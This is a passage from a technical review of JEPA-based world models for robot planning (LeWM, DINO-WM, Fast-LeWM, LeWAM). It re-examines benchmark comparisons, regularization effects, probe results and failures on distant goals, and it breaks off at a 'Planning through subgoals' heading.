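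### Push-T with and without proprioception

LeWM's largest lead is on Push-T, where its success rate is 96% against DINO-WM's 74%. This lead depends on whether DINO-WM receives proprioception, which in Push-T would be a direct reading of the dot's position. Zhou and colleagues designed DINO-WM to use proprioception where it is available, appending it to each patch vector. Maes and colleagues left it out "for a fair comparison", since LeWM uses only images.

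Their three-run comparison on Push-T gives DINO-WM a very different result:

| | Success on Push-T, three training runs |
|---|---|
| LeWM | 96.0 ± 2.83% |
| DINO-WM | 92.0 ± 1.63% |
| PLDM | 78.0 ± 5.0% |

Maes and colleagues write that they exclude proprioception unless they specify otherwise, and they don't specify otherwise for this DINO-WM. Taken literally, this means the 92% comes from images alone. That is hard to believe, because the same model can't have a success rate of both 74% and 92% on the same task when the rate varies by only a few points between training runs.

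The rest of the evidence also points to proprioception, so the 92% almost certainly includes it. Maes and colleagues write on their project page that LeWM beats DINO-WM on Push-T even when DINO-WM has proprioception, so they must have a result for that version, and 92% is the only one in the paper that fits. Zhou and colleagues, whose model was designed to use proprioception, reported 90% in their main results and 92% in their further experiments. When Oberweger and colleagues trained DINO-WM on images alone, it reached 76%, close to the lower figure of 74%.

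With it, LeWM's lead shrinks from 22 points to 4, or two episodes in 50. Each run covers 50 episodes, so its success rate is an even percentage. DINO-WM's runs must have scored 90, 92 and 94, the only three even percentages that average 92 with a spread of 1.63. LeWM's must have scored either 92, 98 and 98 or 94, 94 and 100. In both cases, LeWM's weakest run was no better than DINO-WM's best. LeWM may still be slightly ahead, but three runs on the same 50 episodes aren't enough to establish that.

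The dot's position may help so much because the planner makes little use of the position information already in DINO-WM's latents, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. Maes and colleagues trained simple probes to recover the position from the latents. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers, had a mean squared error of 1.888 with DINO-WM and 0.052 with LeWM. A small neural network did about equally well with both, at 0.003 and 0.004, so DINO-WM's latents do contain the position, but it is harder to extract. The planner compares latents by plain squared distance, and the dot covers only a few of the 196 patches, so an error in its position may add little to the cost. Success on Push-T depends on the dot as well as the block, so such errors could be enough to turn many near misses into failures.

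The fairness of excluding proprioception depends on the robot. Most robots have sensors that measure their joint angles, so excluding these readings puts DINO-WM at a disadvantage it would rarely have in practice. But LeWM didn't have them either, and might also improve with them. When both models use only images, LeWM is clearly better on Push-T. The size of its lead is less certain, because its success rate fell from 96% to 86.4% in the rerun. The published 96% is nearly two standard deviations above the average of the ten new sets of episodes, so it seems to have come from a favourable sample.

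### A small lead on Reacher

On Reacher, LeWM's original 7-point lead over DINO-WM could easily have been due to chance, but the reruns make it more credible. LeWM was 5.0 points ahead in Oberweger and colleagues' test and 5.1 points ahead in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, where each rate is based on two training runs. Gao and Xu measured a success rate of 83.4% for LeWM across seven seeds, close to its rate in both of those tests. The best estimate of LeWM's lead is about 5 points.

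On Reacher, Maes and colleagues report 86% for LeWM and 79% for DINO-WM, while Zhou and colleagues reported 92% for DINO-WM. The 92% is not directly comparable with the other two figures because the tests used different recordings and chose goals differently. Zhou and colleagues drew goals at random, while Maes and colleagues took them from 25 steps later in a recording. The original DINO-WM may also have used proprioception, which on Reacher would give it the joint angles that define success. The reruns put DINO-WM at about 77% under the newer conditions, so careless training by Maes and colleagues does not explain their 79%.

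### Was DINO-WM trained fairly?

DINO-WM's 10 epochs in this comparison, against 100 in the original paper, sound like a tenth of the training, but the new data sets are mostly larger, so each epoch contains more. Multiplying episodes, steps and epochs gives the approximate number of frames that each DINO-WM processed in training:

| Task | Zhou and colleagues | Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
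| Two rooms and a door | 9.6 million | 9.2 million |
| Reacher | 30 million | 20 million |
| Push-T | about 360 million | 39 million |

DINO-WM received nearly the same amount of training as in the DINO-WM paper on the two-room tasks, and a third less on Reacher. It received much less only on Push-T, where 10 epochs were still enough to match the published result, presumably with proprioception, since only that version reaches 92%. The DINO-WM paper has no equivalent of OGBench-Cube, but DINO-WM outperformed LeWM on that task. The shorter training is therefore unlikely to explain LeWM's leads.

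LeWM's training time is somewhat uncertain. Singh noticed that the paper gives 10 epochs but the released configuration specifies 100. If the published LeWM had trained for 100 epochs and DINO-WM for 10, the comparison would be unfair. But Singh's version matched or beat the released model in Two-Room, the simplest task, after 10 epochs, so LeWM doesn't seem to need more, at least on that task.

Tuning is a more serious concern. Maes and colleagues report testing LeWM's predictor size, dropout and SIGReg weight on Push-T, and some of these choices made a large difference. They kept the same LeWM settings on the other three tasks and ran DINO-WM with its original settings. LeWM's biggest lead is therefore on the task where they tried the most alternatives. This doesn't make the Push-T result wrong, but it is a reason to expect a smaller lead on a new task that nobody has tuned for.

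For PLDM, by contrast, Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations of loss weights on Push-T and used the best one for all four tasks. PLDM's weights were tuned for each environment in its original paper, so tuning them separately might improve its results on the other three tasks. LeWM also used one setting for all tasks.

The amount of data may also favour LeWM, because all four tasks have at least 10,000 episodes and DINO-WM's pretrained encoder should help most when there are few. Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWM is more data-efficient than earlier approaches, but they report no planning test with fewer episodes. These results therefore can't tell someone with a few hundred episodes from a real robot which model to choose. DINO-WM's 8% success on Push-T with 200 episodes suggests that neither may be good enough.

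## Why it fell short on OGBench-Cube and Two-Room

LeWM succeeded less often than DINO-WM in Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks, and on OGBench-Cube, the most visually complex. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg, the training term that prevents collapse, hurt LeWM in Two-Room. On OGBench-Cube, they suspect that a three-dimensional scene makes the encoder harder to train from scratch, whereas DINO-WM's encoder is pretrained. Later experiments support a modified version of the Two-Room explanation. The OGBench-Cube explanation is weaker, because LeWM's latents encode the cube's position about as well as DINO-WM's do, and success depends only on that position.

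### Two coordinates in a 192-number latent

Only the dot moves in Two-Room, so two numbers are enough to give its position. But SIGReg pushes LeWM's 192-number latents toward an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution that varies equally and independently in every direction. It projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and compares each projection with a standard bell curve. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches too.

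To satisfy SIGReg, the encoder would have to compute 192 uncorrelated numbers from two coordinates. This is possible in principle. If a coordinate $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\cos(\pi x)$, $\cos(2\pi x)$, $\cos(3\pi x)$ and so on are all uncorrelated, although each depends only on $x$. But each rises and falls faster than the one before, so a short move of the dot can change the later ones as much as a long move.

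Latents like these would make planning harder, because the planner scores a plan by its squared distance from the goal's latent. In a perfect 192-dimensional Gaussian, the squared distance between two unrelated latents averages 384, and about two thirds of pairs are within 10% of that. A plan that ends in the wrong room would then score only slightly worse than one that ends halfway to the goal. LeWM's latents can't be this bad, because it would fail far more often if they were, but a milder version of the problem would still make mediocre plans hard to rank.

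### Reading the position is not the same as planning with it

Maes and colleagues also used probes to recover the dot's position in Two-Room. The table shows the correlation $r$ between the probes' estimates and the dot's true position, next to the planning success rates.

| Two-Room | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.824 | 0.999 | 100% |
| PLDM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 97% |
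| LeWM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 87% |

LeWM's latents clearly contain the position, so Maes and colleagues conclude in their appendix that the planning gap must have another cause, such as the predictor or the planner. This seems to contradict their suggestion elsewhere that SIGReg leaves the latents less structured.

Both statements can be true, because a probe can use only part of the latent, while the planning cost includes all of it. Suppose 2 of the latent's 192 numbers are the dot's coordinates and the other 190 are fast-changing functions of them. A linear probe would give those 190 a weight of zero and recover the position perfectly. The planning cost adds up the differences in all 192, so the two coordinates would make up only about 1% of it.

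DINO-WM's results also show that linear probe accuracy is a poor predictor of planning success. DINO-WM had the worst position readout of the three, yet it reached every goal. On Push-T, the linear readout of the block's angle was worse in Gao and Xu's faster variant of LeWM than in LeWM ($r$ = 0.828 versus 0.902), but both models succeeded in 96% of episodes.

PLDM reached 97% in Two-Room, which is evidence against blaming the Gaussian target alone. Its loss also requires every number in the latent to vary and penalises correlations between them, so it too has to spread two coordinates over many numbers. Unlike LeWM's loss, PLDM's also has a term that keeps the latents of consecutive frames close together, which could preserve a link between latent distance and the number of steps to the goal. Zhu and colleagues' straightening penalty also constrains consecutive latents, and it too helped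 in Two-Room. SIGReg may therefore do harm in Two-Room mainly because nothing else in LeWM's loss preserves that link.

### Relaxing the Gaussian requirement

*Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie et al., 2026) tested the regularizer more directly. It kept LeWM's encoder, predictor and training schedule but applied SIGReg to several small random projections of the latent instead of the whole latent. With 32 projections, each has only 6 numbers, and SIGReg no longer constrains how one projection varies with another. The original SIGReg sets a target for all 18,528 distinct entries in the covariance matrix of the 192-number latent, while the 32 projections impose only 32 × 21 = 672 conditions on it.

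The table gives success rates over six random seeds.

| Regularizer | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg (plain LeWM) | 84.3 ± 4.2% | 82.7 ± 4.4% | 84.7 ± 6.5% | 67.3 ± 5.0% |
| 1 projection of 192 numbers | 87.0 ± 4.4% | 82.0 ± 6.3% | 84.7 ± 5.5% | 68.0 ± 6.2% |
| 16 projections of 12 numbers | 93.7 ± 4.3% | 81.0 ± 2.1% | 89.0 ± 5.3% | 69.0 ± 8.7% |
| 32 projections of 6 numbers | 95.0 ± 2.8% | 84.0 ± 4.0% | 28.0 ± 5.2% | 76.3 ± 6.0% |

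The gain in Two-Room is convincing. All six settings with more than one projection reached at least 91%, while the control with a single full-size projection did about as well as plain LeWM. If each seed is a separate test of 50 episodes, the improvement from 84.3% to 95.0% is more than four standard errors.

The gain on OGBench-Cube is much less certain. Success reached 76.3% with 32 projections but was between 67% and 71% at the other six settings. Zhao and colleagues chose the number of projections separately for Push-T, where 32 would have worked very badly, so their method adds a setting to tune. They also had to keep the projections fixed and orthogonal. With random projections that weren't orthogonal, success in Two-Room dropped to 53%, far below plain LeWM.

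To check their explanation, they measured how many directions the latents actually use. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank equals 192 when all directions vary equally and 2 when two directions share all the variance equally. The new regularizer lowered it most in Two-Room and OGBench-Cube, the tasks where success rose most. This fits the idea that SIGReg spreads simple scenes over too many directions, but four tasks are a small sample for a correlation.

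*VISReg* changes the regularizer in a way that may not help here. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VISReg*, point out that SIGReg's gradient fades as latents collapse, just when training needs it most. Their version controls scale and shape separately. One term pushes the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each of the $D$ numbers toward 1,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scale}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}(1-\sigma_j)^2$$

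and another compares the sorted values along random directions with those of a bell curve. Training was more stable than with SIGReg on image collections with little variety, which sounds promising for Two-Room. But LeWM's latents have not collapsed there, since probes can read the dot's position almost perfectly. VISReg also keeps the isotropic Gaussian as its target, so it would still ask for 192 independent directions. Wu and colleagues tested it on image tasks such as classification and segmentation, which don't show whether it improves planning.

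Gao and Xu also list *Subspace-decomposed JEPAs*, by Lucas Thil and colleagues, among papers that develop this kind of regularization, but they don't compare it with LeWM on the four tasks.

### Keeping SIGReg and changing the rest

Gao and Xu's variant, Fast-LeWM, keeps LeWM's encoder design and the full SIGReg term. It replaces the predictor with one that directly predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions, and success in Two-Room rose from 87% to 98%. Fast-LeWM averaged 95.4% over seven seeds. A 192-dimensional Gaussian target therefore doesn't prevent a high success rate in this task.

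Most of the gain came from the new predictor design. Fast-LeWM also has a training loss that covers several prediction distances, but without that loss its success rate was still 96%. When Gao and Xu added a similar loss to the original LeWM, its success rate reached only 90%.

This doesn't completely rule out SIGReg as a cause, because Gao and Xu retrained the encoder together with the new predictor, which can change the latents even when the encoder's design stays the same. *Sub-JEPA* has the reverse problem. Zhao and colleagues changed only the regularizer, but their model's predictions also drifted less over long rollouts in Two-Room. Freezing the released LeWM encoder and training only a new predictor on its latents could separate the two causes.

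Fu and Ning provide the best evidence that the search matters, because they did not change the trained model. Plain LeWM's success rate in Two-Room rose above 90% when CEM started from a learned guess or when MPPI replaced CEM. The latents and the predictor were therefore good enough for most of the episodes that CEM had failed. This result fits the explanation based on distances, because if latent distance is a weak signal far from the goal, a search that starts closer to a good plan depends on it less.

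In Two-Room, SIGReg probably contributes to the shortfall by making latent distance less useful, even though it leaves the position readable. A better predictor or a better search can make up for most of this. Maes and colleagues report how SIGReg's weight affects success on Push-T but not in Two-Room, where lowering it would be the simplest test of their explanation.

### What LeWM's latents leave out on OGBench-Cube

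Maes and colleagues trained the same kind of probes on OGBench-Cube. The table gives $r$ for the neural-network probes. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis.

| OGBench-Cube | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Gripper position | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Gripper opening | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.976 |
| Arm joint angles | 0.870 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Arm joint velocities | 0.852 | 0.536 | 0.386 |
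| Gripper yaw | 0.917 | 0.117 | 0.213 |
| Cube yaw | 0.304 | 0.106 | 0.164 |
| Planning success | 86% | 65% | 74% |

LeWM matches DINO-WM when probed for the positions of the cube and the gripper, and its linear probe for the cube's position is slightly better. It does much worse on joint velocities and gripper yaw. Neither is part of the success criterion, but they could matter if moving the cube to its target depends on them.

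### Velocity is probably a false lead

A still image contains no velocity unless it is blurred. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turned this observation into a short proof. If the renderer $g$ draws the image from the positions $q_t$ alone, the latent is

$$z_t = E(g(q_t))$$

for any encoder $E$. The latent is therefore a function of the positions, and no encoder can add information about velocity that the positions don't already give. The same applies to the goal image. A planner that compares the final latent with the goal's latent can't prefer an arm that stops at the goal to one that sweeps through it.

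DINO-WM's encoder also processes one frame at a time, so its $r$ of 0.852 for joint velocities needs another explanation. The scripted controller may tend to make the same movements from the same poses, which would make it possible to predict velocity from pose. Another possibility is leakage between the probe's training and test data. Neighbouring frames of an episode look almost alike and have similar velocities, so a probe trained on one can predict the velocity in the other without having learned a general rule. Zhang and colleagues' probe first explained about 86% of the variation in velocity, but this apparent success vanished when they put whole episodes into either the training or the test set. Maes and colleagues don't describe how they divided their frames.

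Zhang and colleagues split the data by episode and found that a linear probe could not recover joint velocity from the released OGBench-Cube model. The probe failed even with the latents of three successive frames, which is harder to explain because the differences between positions should reveal some movement. Errors in the position readout may have been larger than the movements. The paper's proof doesn't cover this case, and LeWM's predictor receives three frames on OGBench-Cube, so it could use motion that a linear probe can't find.

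Planning success doesn't follow the velocity probe either. PLDM's latents gave a better estimate of joint velocity than LeWM's, but PLDM succeeded less often.

### Gripper yaw could matter

Yaw is visible in a still image, so the proof doesn't explain LeWM's poor result. The decoded rollouts point to the same weakness. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to turn LeWM's latents back into images, then gave the model three real frames and had it predict the rest from the actions alone. On Push-T, the decoded images closely followed the real movements of the dot and the block. On OGBench-Cube, they kept the scene's layout and the cube's movement but lost the gripper's angle as the rollout went on. The decoder works only from the latents, so these images don't show whether the encoder failed to store the angle or the predictor lost it. The weak probe results suggest that the encoder is at least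 partly responsible.

A gripper at the wrong angle may push the cube away instead of closing around it. DINO-WM's latents don't represent the cube's yaw well, so its planner probably can't compute the angle between gripper and cube. It may not need to, because the goal image comes from a successful recording and often shows the gripper at a suitable angle. If DINO-WM's latents include the gripper's angle, matching the goal image also steers the gripper toward it. LeWM's planning objective would hardly change if the gripper's angle were wrong.

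The ranking of the three models fits this explanation. DINO-WM has the best yaw readout and the highest success rate, LeWM is second in both, and PLDM is third. But the readouts of the joint angles and the gripper opening rank the models in the same order, and three models are too few to show which of these quantities explains the difference in success. A better test would use only episodes where the cube has to move, and record the gripper's angle whenever a grasp fails.

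Even if yaw matters, LeWM's poor encoding of it doesn't limit success to 74%. Plain LeWM reached 90.0% on this task when planning started from Fu and Ning's learned first guess, which may have supplied the gripper rotation that LeWM's planning cost can't reward. Zhu and colleagues reached 87.3% without such a guess by straightening the latent paths. Fast-LeWM's new predictor helped less here than in Two-Room. Fast-LeWM scored 80% with the original seed but averaged 71.7% over seven seeds, only slightly above the 67% to 70% that other groups measured for LeWM. Gao and Xu also trained Fast-LeWM with smaller batches on this task, so the predictor may not account for all of the gain.

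Pretraining may well explain DINO-WM's good result, but a model can do well here without it. In Oberweger and colleagues' tests, DINO-WM lost to Delta-JEPA, which learns its encoder from the task's recordings, as LeWM does. An encoder trained from scratch can therefore handle the scene. The training objective strongly affects what that encoder stores and how well latent distance guides the search.

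### When Gaussian latents recover the true state

Two of LeWM's authors have also studied in theory when a Gaussian target produces good latents. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analysed LeJEPA, the method from which LeWM takes SIGReg. They assume a world whose true state $z$ consists of $N$ independent Gaussian variables, such as the angles of an arm's joints. From one observation to the next, the state changes by

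$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two states. Let $h(z)$ be the latent that the encoder computes from an image of state $z$. Training looks for the $h$ that solves

$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z) \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

They proved that every best solution has the form $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The reason is that bending the state makes it less predictable. Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of the variance. The correlation between successive values is

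$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

When $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature keeps a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73. Training selects for the most predictable features, which are the linear ones.

This would be ideal for planning, because rotations and reflections preserve distances. The plan that ends closest to the goal in the latent space would also end closest to it in the real one. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time, the linear guarantee holds only if the state is Gaussian.

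Recordings of an agent pursuing goals rarely look like that. To see how much this matters, Klindt and colleagues trained small encoders with two outputs on poses of Reacher's two-joint arm. The poses were either Gaussian-distributed or taken from LeWM's own Reacher recordings, in which a trained policy moves the arm. An $R^2$ of 1 means a linear formula recovers the joint angles perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

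| Training poses | $R^2$, shoulder | $R^2$, wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\rho = 0.99$ | 0.95 (both joints together) | |
| Recorded, 1 step apart | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Recorded, 4 steps apart | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Recorded, 8 steps apart | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Recorded, 16 steps apart | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Klindt and colleagues report that the total $R^2$ never exceeds 0.5 in the recorded condition, but this figure measures how well the true angles predict the latent. For the opposite direction, recovering the angles from the latent, the fair comparison is 0.95 against about 0.8 in the best case. LeWM's frames are 5 steps apart, which falls between the rows for 4 and 8.

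The test also favours the Gaussian encoder, because Klindt and colleagues scored both encoders on Gaussian-distributed poses. The recorded poses break several assumptions at once. The wrist spends much of its time near two positions, the two joints change at different speeds, and the shoulder sometimes turns past a half circle, where different angles give the same picture. The drop is real, but it can't be attributed to the non-Gaussian distribution alone.

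The theorem is at best a partial guide to LeWM, because it covers an encoder without actions or a predictor, and assumes a latent with exactly as many numbers as the true state. Klindt and colleagues also tried wider latents in a simulation with eight true variables and could still recover the state. This is consistent with the Two-Room results, where probes recover position well from LeWM's latent. But recovering the state from a wide latent doesn't guarantee that distances in the latent are right, because the extra numbers also count toward the planning cost.

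The theorem also does not predict which tasks LeWM does badly on. None of the four data sets comes from a Gaussian random walk, and LeWM beats DINO-WM on Reacher, even though Klindt and colleagues showed poor recovery on that task. Non-Gaussian data can therefore be only part of the explanation for Two-Room and OGBench-Cube.

They advise collecting data with exploration that resembles an even random walk through the possible states. This would be easy in Two-Room, where the dot could wander through both rooms instead of heading for the door. It would be much harder on OGBench-Cube, because an arm that moves at random seldom picks up a cube, so the recordings would contain few of the grasps that the predictor has to learn.

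## Distant goals and changed scenes

On Push-T, LeWM and DINO-WM both fail to reach most goals 50 or more simulator steps away, at least twice the distance in the standard test. Two groups found this in October 2026 by taking the goal image from later in the recorded episode.

| Success on Push-T | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 68.7% | 12.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
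| DINO-WM | 84% | 16% | 0% | not reported |

The LeWM results come from Minghao Fu, Tavis Siebert, Eryk Halicki and Balestriero, who used LeWM as a baseline for their model, LeWAM. The DINO-WM results come from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*. The two tests used different methods to choose starting points, so the table doesn't show which model performs better at longer distances. But in both tests, success falls by more than 50 points when the distance doubles.

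LeWM's success rate fell even more steeply on OGBench-Cube, from 100% at 25 steps to 0% at 50. These tests started at the beginning of an episode. The arm probably spends the first 25 steps approaching the cube, so the shortest test may not have required a grasp. Singh found the same pattern in short and long tests of the released LeWM in Two-Room.

### Why distance is hard

A planner can handle a distant goal by searching for longer plans, or by repeatedly making 25-step plans and relying on each one to bring the agent closer.

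Longer plans need longer rollouts, and every predicted latent feeds into the next prediction. Suppose that each prediction adds an error $e$ and multiplies the error already present by $g$. After $H$ predictions the total is

$$e\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{g^H - 1}{g - 1}$$

With $g = 1.2$, the error is about $7e$ after the 5 predictions of a standard plan and about $187e$ after the 20 predictions that 100 steps require. With $g = 1$, it would grow from $5e$ to $20e$. Contact between objects raises $g$, because a small error in the dot's position can determine whether it hits the block or slides past.

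The search also gets harder because a 100-step Push-T plan has 200 numbers instead of 50, while the cross-entropy method (CEM) still draws 300 samples per round. Each sample also takes four times as many predictions, which would raise LeWM's planning time from about one second to about four.

Short plans avoid both problems, but they only work if the latent distance to the goal falls steadily along the way, which it may not do around an obstacle. In Push-T, the dot often has to leave the block and circle round it before it can push in the right direction, and this detour may not improve the plan's score if the planner scores only the next 25 steps. Liu and colleagues' curve example showed that such a planner can get stuck even when all its predictions are perfect.

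Latent distance can mislead the planner within a single plan too. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) point out that a plan can end close to the goal in latent space even though the state decoded from its final latent doesn't match the goal. They added a cost term that compares the decoded states, started the search from a learned guess, and refined the actions with gradients. Average success over four control tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8% with the released LeWM models unchanged. These results are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the new cost term contributed.

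### Mario and the first obstacle

*LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a hobby project from July 2026, shows how a model can predict well and still fail to make progress. The developer rebuilt LeWM's architecture from scratch and trained it on recordings of the video game Super Mario Bros. The recordings contained 737,134 frames from 280 episodes across 32 levels. The model had LeWM's 192-number latent and SIGReg weight, and its actions were the states of six controller buttons over five frames.

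On episodes it had not trained on, the model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines. One baseline assumes that nothing changes, which is hard to beat in a game where neighbouring frames look alike. Planning toward nearby goal images also worked, and Mario stopped two and five pixels from the targets. But when Bai moved the goal further into the level, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle or reach a single distant goal image.

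Poor short-range prediction is therefore an unlikely cause. A distant screenshot may give the planner very little guidance, because plans that end just before and just after a pipe can both look almost nothing like the goal. LeMario is one person's experiment with one game, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures it, but the controlled tests on Push-T suggest the same explanation.

### Predicting 25 steps at once

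LeWM needs five chained predictions to work out where a 25-step plan ends. Fast-LeWM, which Gao and Xu introduced in June 2026, needs only one. It predicts the result of an action prefix, meaning the first $k$ blocks of a plan, directly from the latent of the current image:

$$\text{LeWM:}\quad \hat{z}_{t+k} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat{z}_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{Fast-LeWM:}\quad \hat{z}_{t+k} = G(z_t, p_k)$$

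Here $p_k$ is a vector that summarises the first $k$ action blocks. A small transformer computes $p_1$ to $p_5$ together, with a causal mask that keeps later actions out of earlier summaries. It also receives the current latent, $z_t$, because the same movement of the dot can push the block or miss it, depending on their positions. A second network, $G$, combines $z_t$ with each summary to predict the corresponding future latent.

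Training compares all of these predictions with the latents of the real frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \lVert \hat{z}_{t+k} - z_{t+k} \rVert_2^2$$

SIGReg stays in the loss. During planning, CEM needs only the last prediction, and the model never uses a predicted latent as input to another prediction.

Gao and Xu also tried a version that predicts each plan's end point twice, once in a single jump of 25 steps and once in two jumps, of 10 and 15 steps. It penalizes the plan if the two predictions differ. This steers CEM away from plans that look good only because of a prediction error.

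| | Predictor calls per candidate plan | Prediction time | Total planning time | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 5 | 19.7 s | 33.7 s | 85.8% |
| Fast-LeWM | 1 | 4.1 s | 16.1 s | 90.5% |
| Fast-LeWM with the check | 3 | 11.9 s | 25.7 s | 92.0% |

The times in this table are totals for all the planning in a complete evaluation on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, so they can't be compared directly with LeWM's 0.98 seconds, which is the average for one plan on a different card. Oberweger and colleagues measured 0.48 seconds per LeWM plan on an RTX 4090. At that rate, 33.7 seconds would be enough for about 70 plans, which would fit a test of 50 episodes with one or two plans each.

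Prediction became 4.8 times faster, but total planning became only 2.1 times faster because encoding images, scoring plans and handling data still took 12 seconds. Even if prediction had taken no time, LeWM's planning would have been only about 2.4 times faster in this test.

Gao and Xu then compared how prediction error grows over 50 simulator steps. LeWM chained ten predictions, and Fast-LeWM chained two jumps of 25 steps. Fast-LeWM had a lower error at every step on all four tasks, and its error grew more slowly in a linear fit. The models' encoders were trained separately, so the errors are distances in different latent spaces. But SIGReg pushes both spaces toward the same Gaussian scale, which makes this comparison fairer than one between LeWM and DINO-WM would be.

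The ablations, in which they removed or changed one part at a time, show what the speed and the higher success rate depend on.

| Version | Average success on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| LeWM | 85.8% |
| LeWM that predicts 25 steps as one long action | 71.0% |
| LeWM trained on chained predictions over several steps | 79.0% |
| Fast-LeWM, trained only on the final prediction | 84.5% |
| Fast-LeWM, action summaries without the current latent | 87.0% |
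| Fast-LeWM | 90.5% |

Lengthening LeWM's prediction step from 5 simulator steps to 25 lowered its average success rate by almost 15 points. Fast-LeWM avoided that loss even without training on the intermediate predictions, which suggests that a causal summary of the actions is a better way to predict far ahead in one step. Training on several prediction distances at once helped Fast-LeWM but seemed to hurt LeWM, perhaps because LeWM's later predictions start from its own earlier errors. If each average comes from about 200 episodes, differences of less than 6 or 7 points could be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether including the current latent in the summaries helps.

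These planning tests followed LeWM's protocol, which sets goals 25 steps away on Push-T, Reacher and OGBench-Cube. For Two-Room, Balestriero and his co-authors say LeWM's goals are 100 steps away, although Singh's results suggest 25. Slower error growth should help with distant goals, but Gao and Xu don't report how success changes with distance. They acknowledge that CEM would still have to search a space that grows with the length of the plan.

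### Learning to propose actions

LeWAM changes the search by starting from actions that resemble those in the recordings, whereas CEM starts from random actions. One branch of its predictor proposes actions from recent latents, the goal's latent and the number of steps remaining, and the other computes the next latent from an action. Its latent has 192 numbers, like LeWM's, and the model has about 17 million parameters.

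The proposal branch learns by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into realistic samples. Training mixes a recorded action sequence $A$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$A^{(s)} = (1-s)\,\epsilon + sA$$

The branch learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. During planning, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in eight steps to reach a plausible action sequence. Different noise produces different sequences. In a test with two doors, proposals from this branch used both doors, while a version that predicted a single average action favoured one door and sometimes hit the wall. CEM's single Gaussian can have the same problem when there are two ways round an obstacle.

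To plan, LeWAM alternates between proposing actions and predicting their result until it has several complete plans. It improves each plan with five gradient updates and keeps the one it predicts will end closest to the goal. The agent carries out five simulator steps, then plans again.

The LeWAM paper's abstract compares these results with "prior JEPAs", but the baseline for all of the figures below is LeWM planned with CEM.

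| | LeWM with CEM | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Success on contact-rich tasks | 28.6% | 89.7% |
| Success with goals 100 steps away, four tasks | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| Plans per second, four tasks | 1.62 | 52.50 |

The contact-rich tasks include two that the LeWM paper did not use. In ToolHang, which requires placing a tool precisely, success rose from 35.4% to 94.7%. In Transport, where two arms pass an object between them, it rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. The long-horizon average covers Push-T, OGBench-Cube and two other robot-arm tasks, Scene and Puzzle. Results varied widely across these tasks. LeWAM reached 82.0% of the distant goals on OGBench-Cube but only 3.3% on Puzzle, where the arm has to press buttons in the right order.

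LeWAM also bases its proposals on the number of steps left before the goal, information that LeWM lacks. The test can supply this number because the goal comes from a recording. A robot with only a photograph of the goal would have to guess it.

The 32.3-fold speedup is the ratio of the two averages in the last row, 52.50 and 1.62 plans per second, measured on an NVIDIA H100. On Push-T, LeWM took 0.414 seconds per plan and LeWAM 0.021, a ratio of about 20. If LeWM carries out all 25 steps of a plan, as in its official settings, LeWAM has to plan five times to cover the same steps, which reduces its advantage in total planning time to about fourfold, but it also gets a new observation of the scene five times as often. At five steps every 0.021 seconds, LeWAM could keep up with a robot that takes more than 200 steps per second.

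Most of LeWAM's success comes from its proposals. On the same four tasks with goals 25 steps away, an agent that carried out the proposed actions without planning succeeded in 86.7% of episodes, and planning raised this to 91.5%. On OGBench-Cube, the proposals alone reached 100%. When Balestriero and his co-authors removed the proposals and planned with CEM on LeWAM's predictions, it did worse than LeWM on Push-T (84.0% against 92.4%) but much better on OGBench-Cube (86.0% against 63.8%). Learning to propose actions seems to have improved the latents for OGBench-Cube but not for Push-T. LeWAM also needs recordings that contain useful behaviour, which a world model alone doesn't require.

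*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which appeared the same month, describes a different model also named LeWAM. None of the results above are from that model.

### Planning through subgoals

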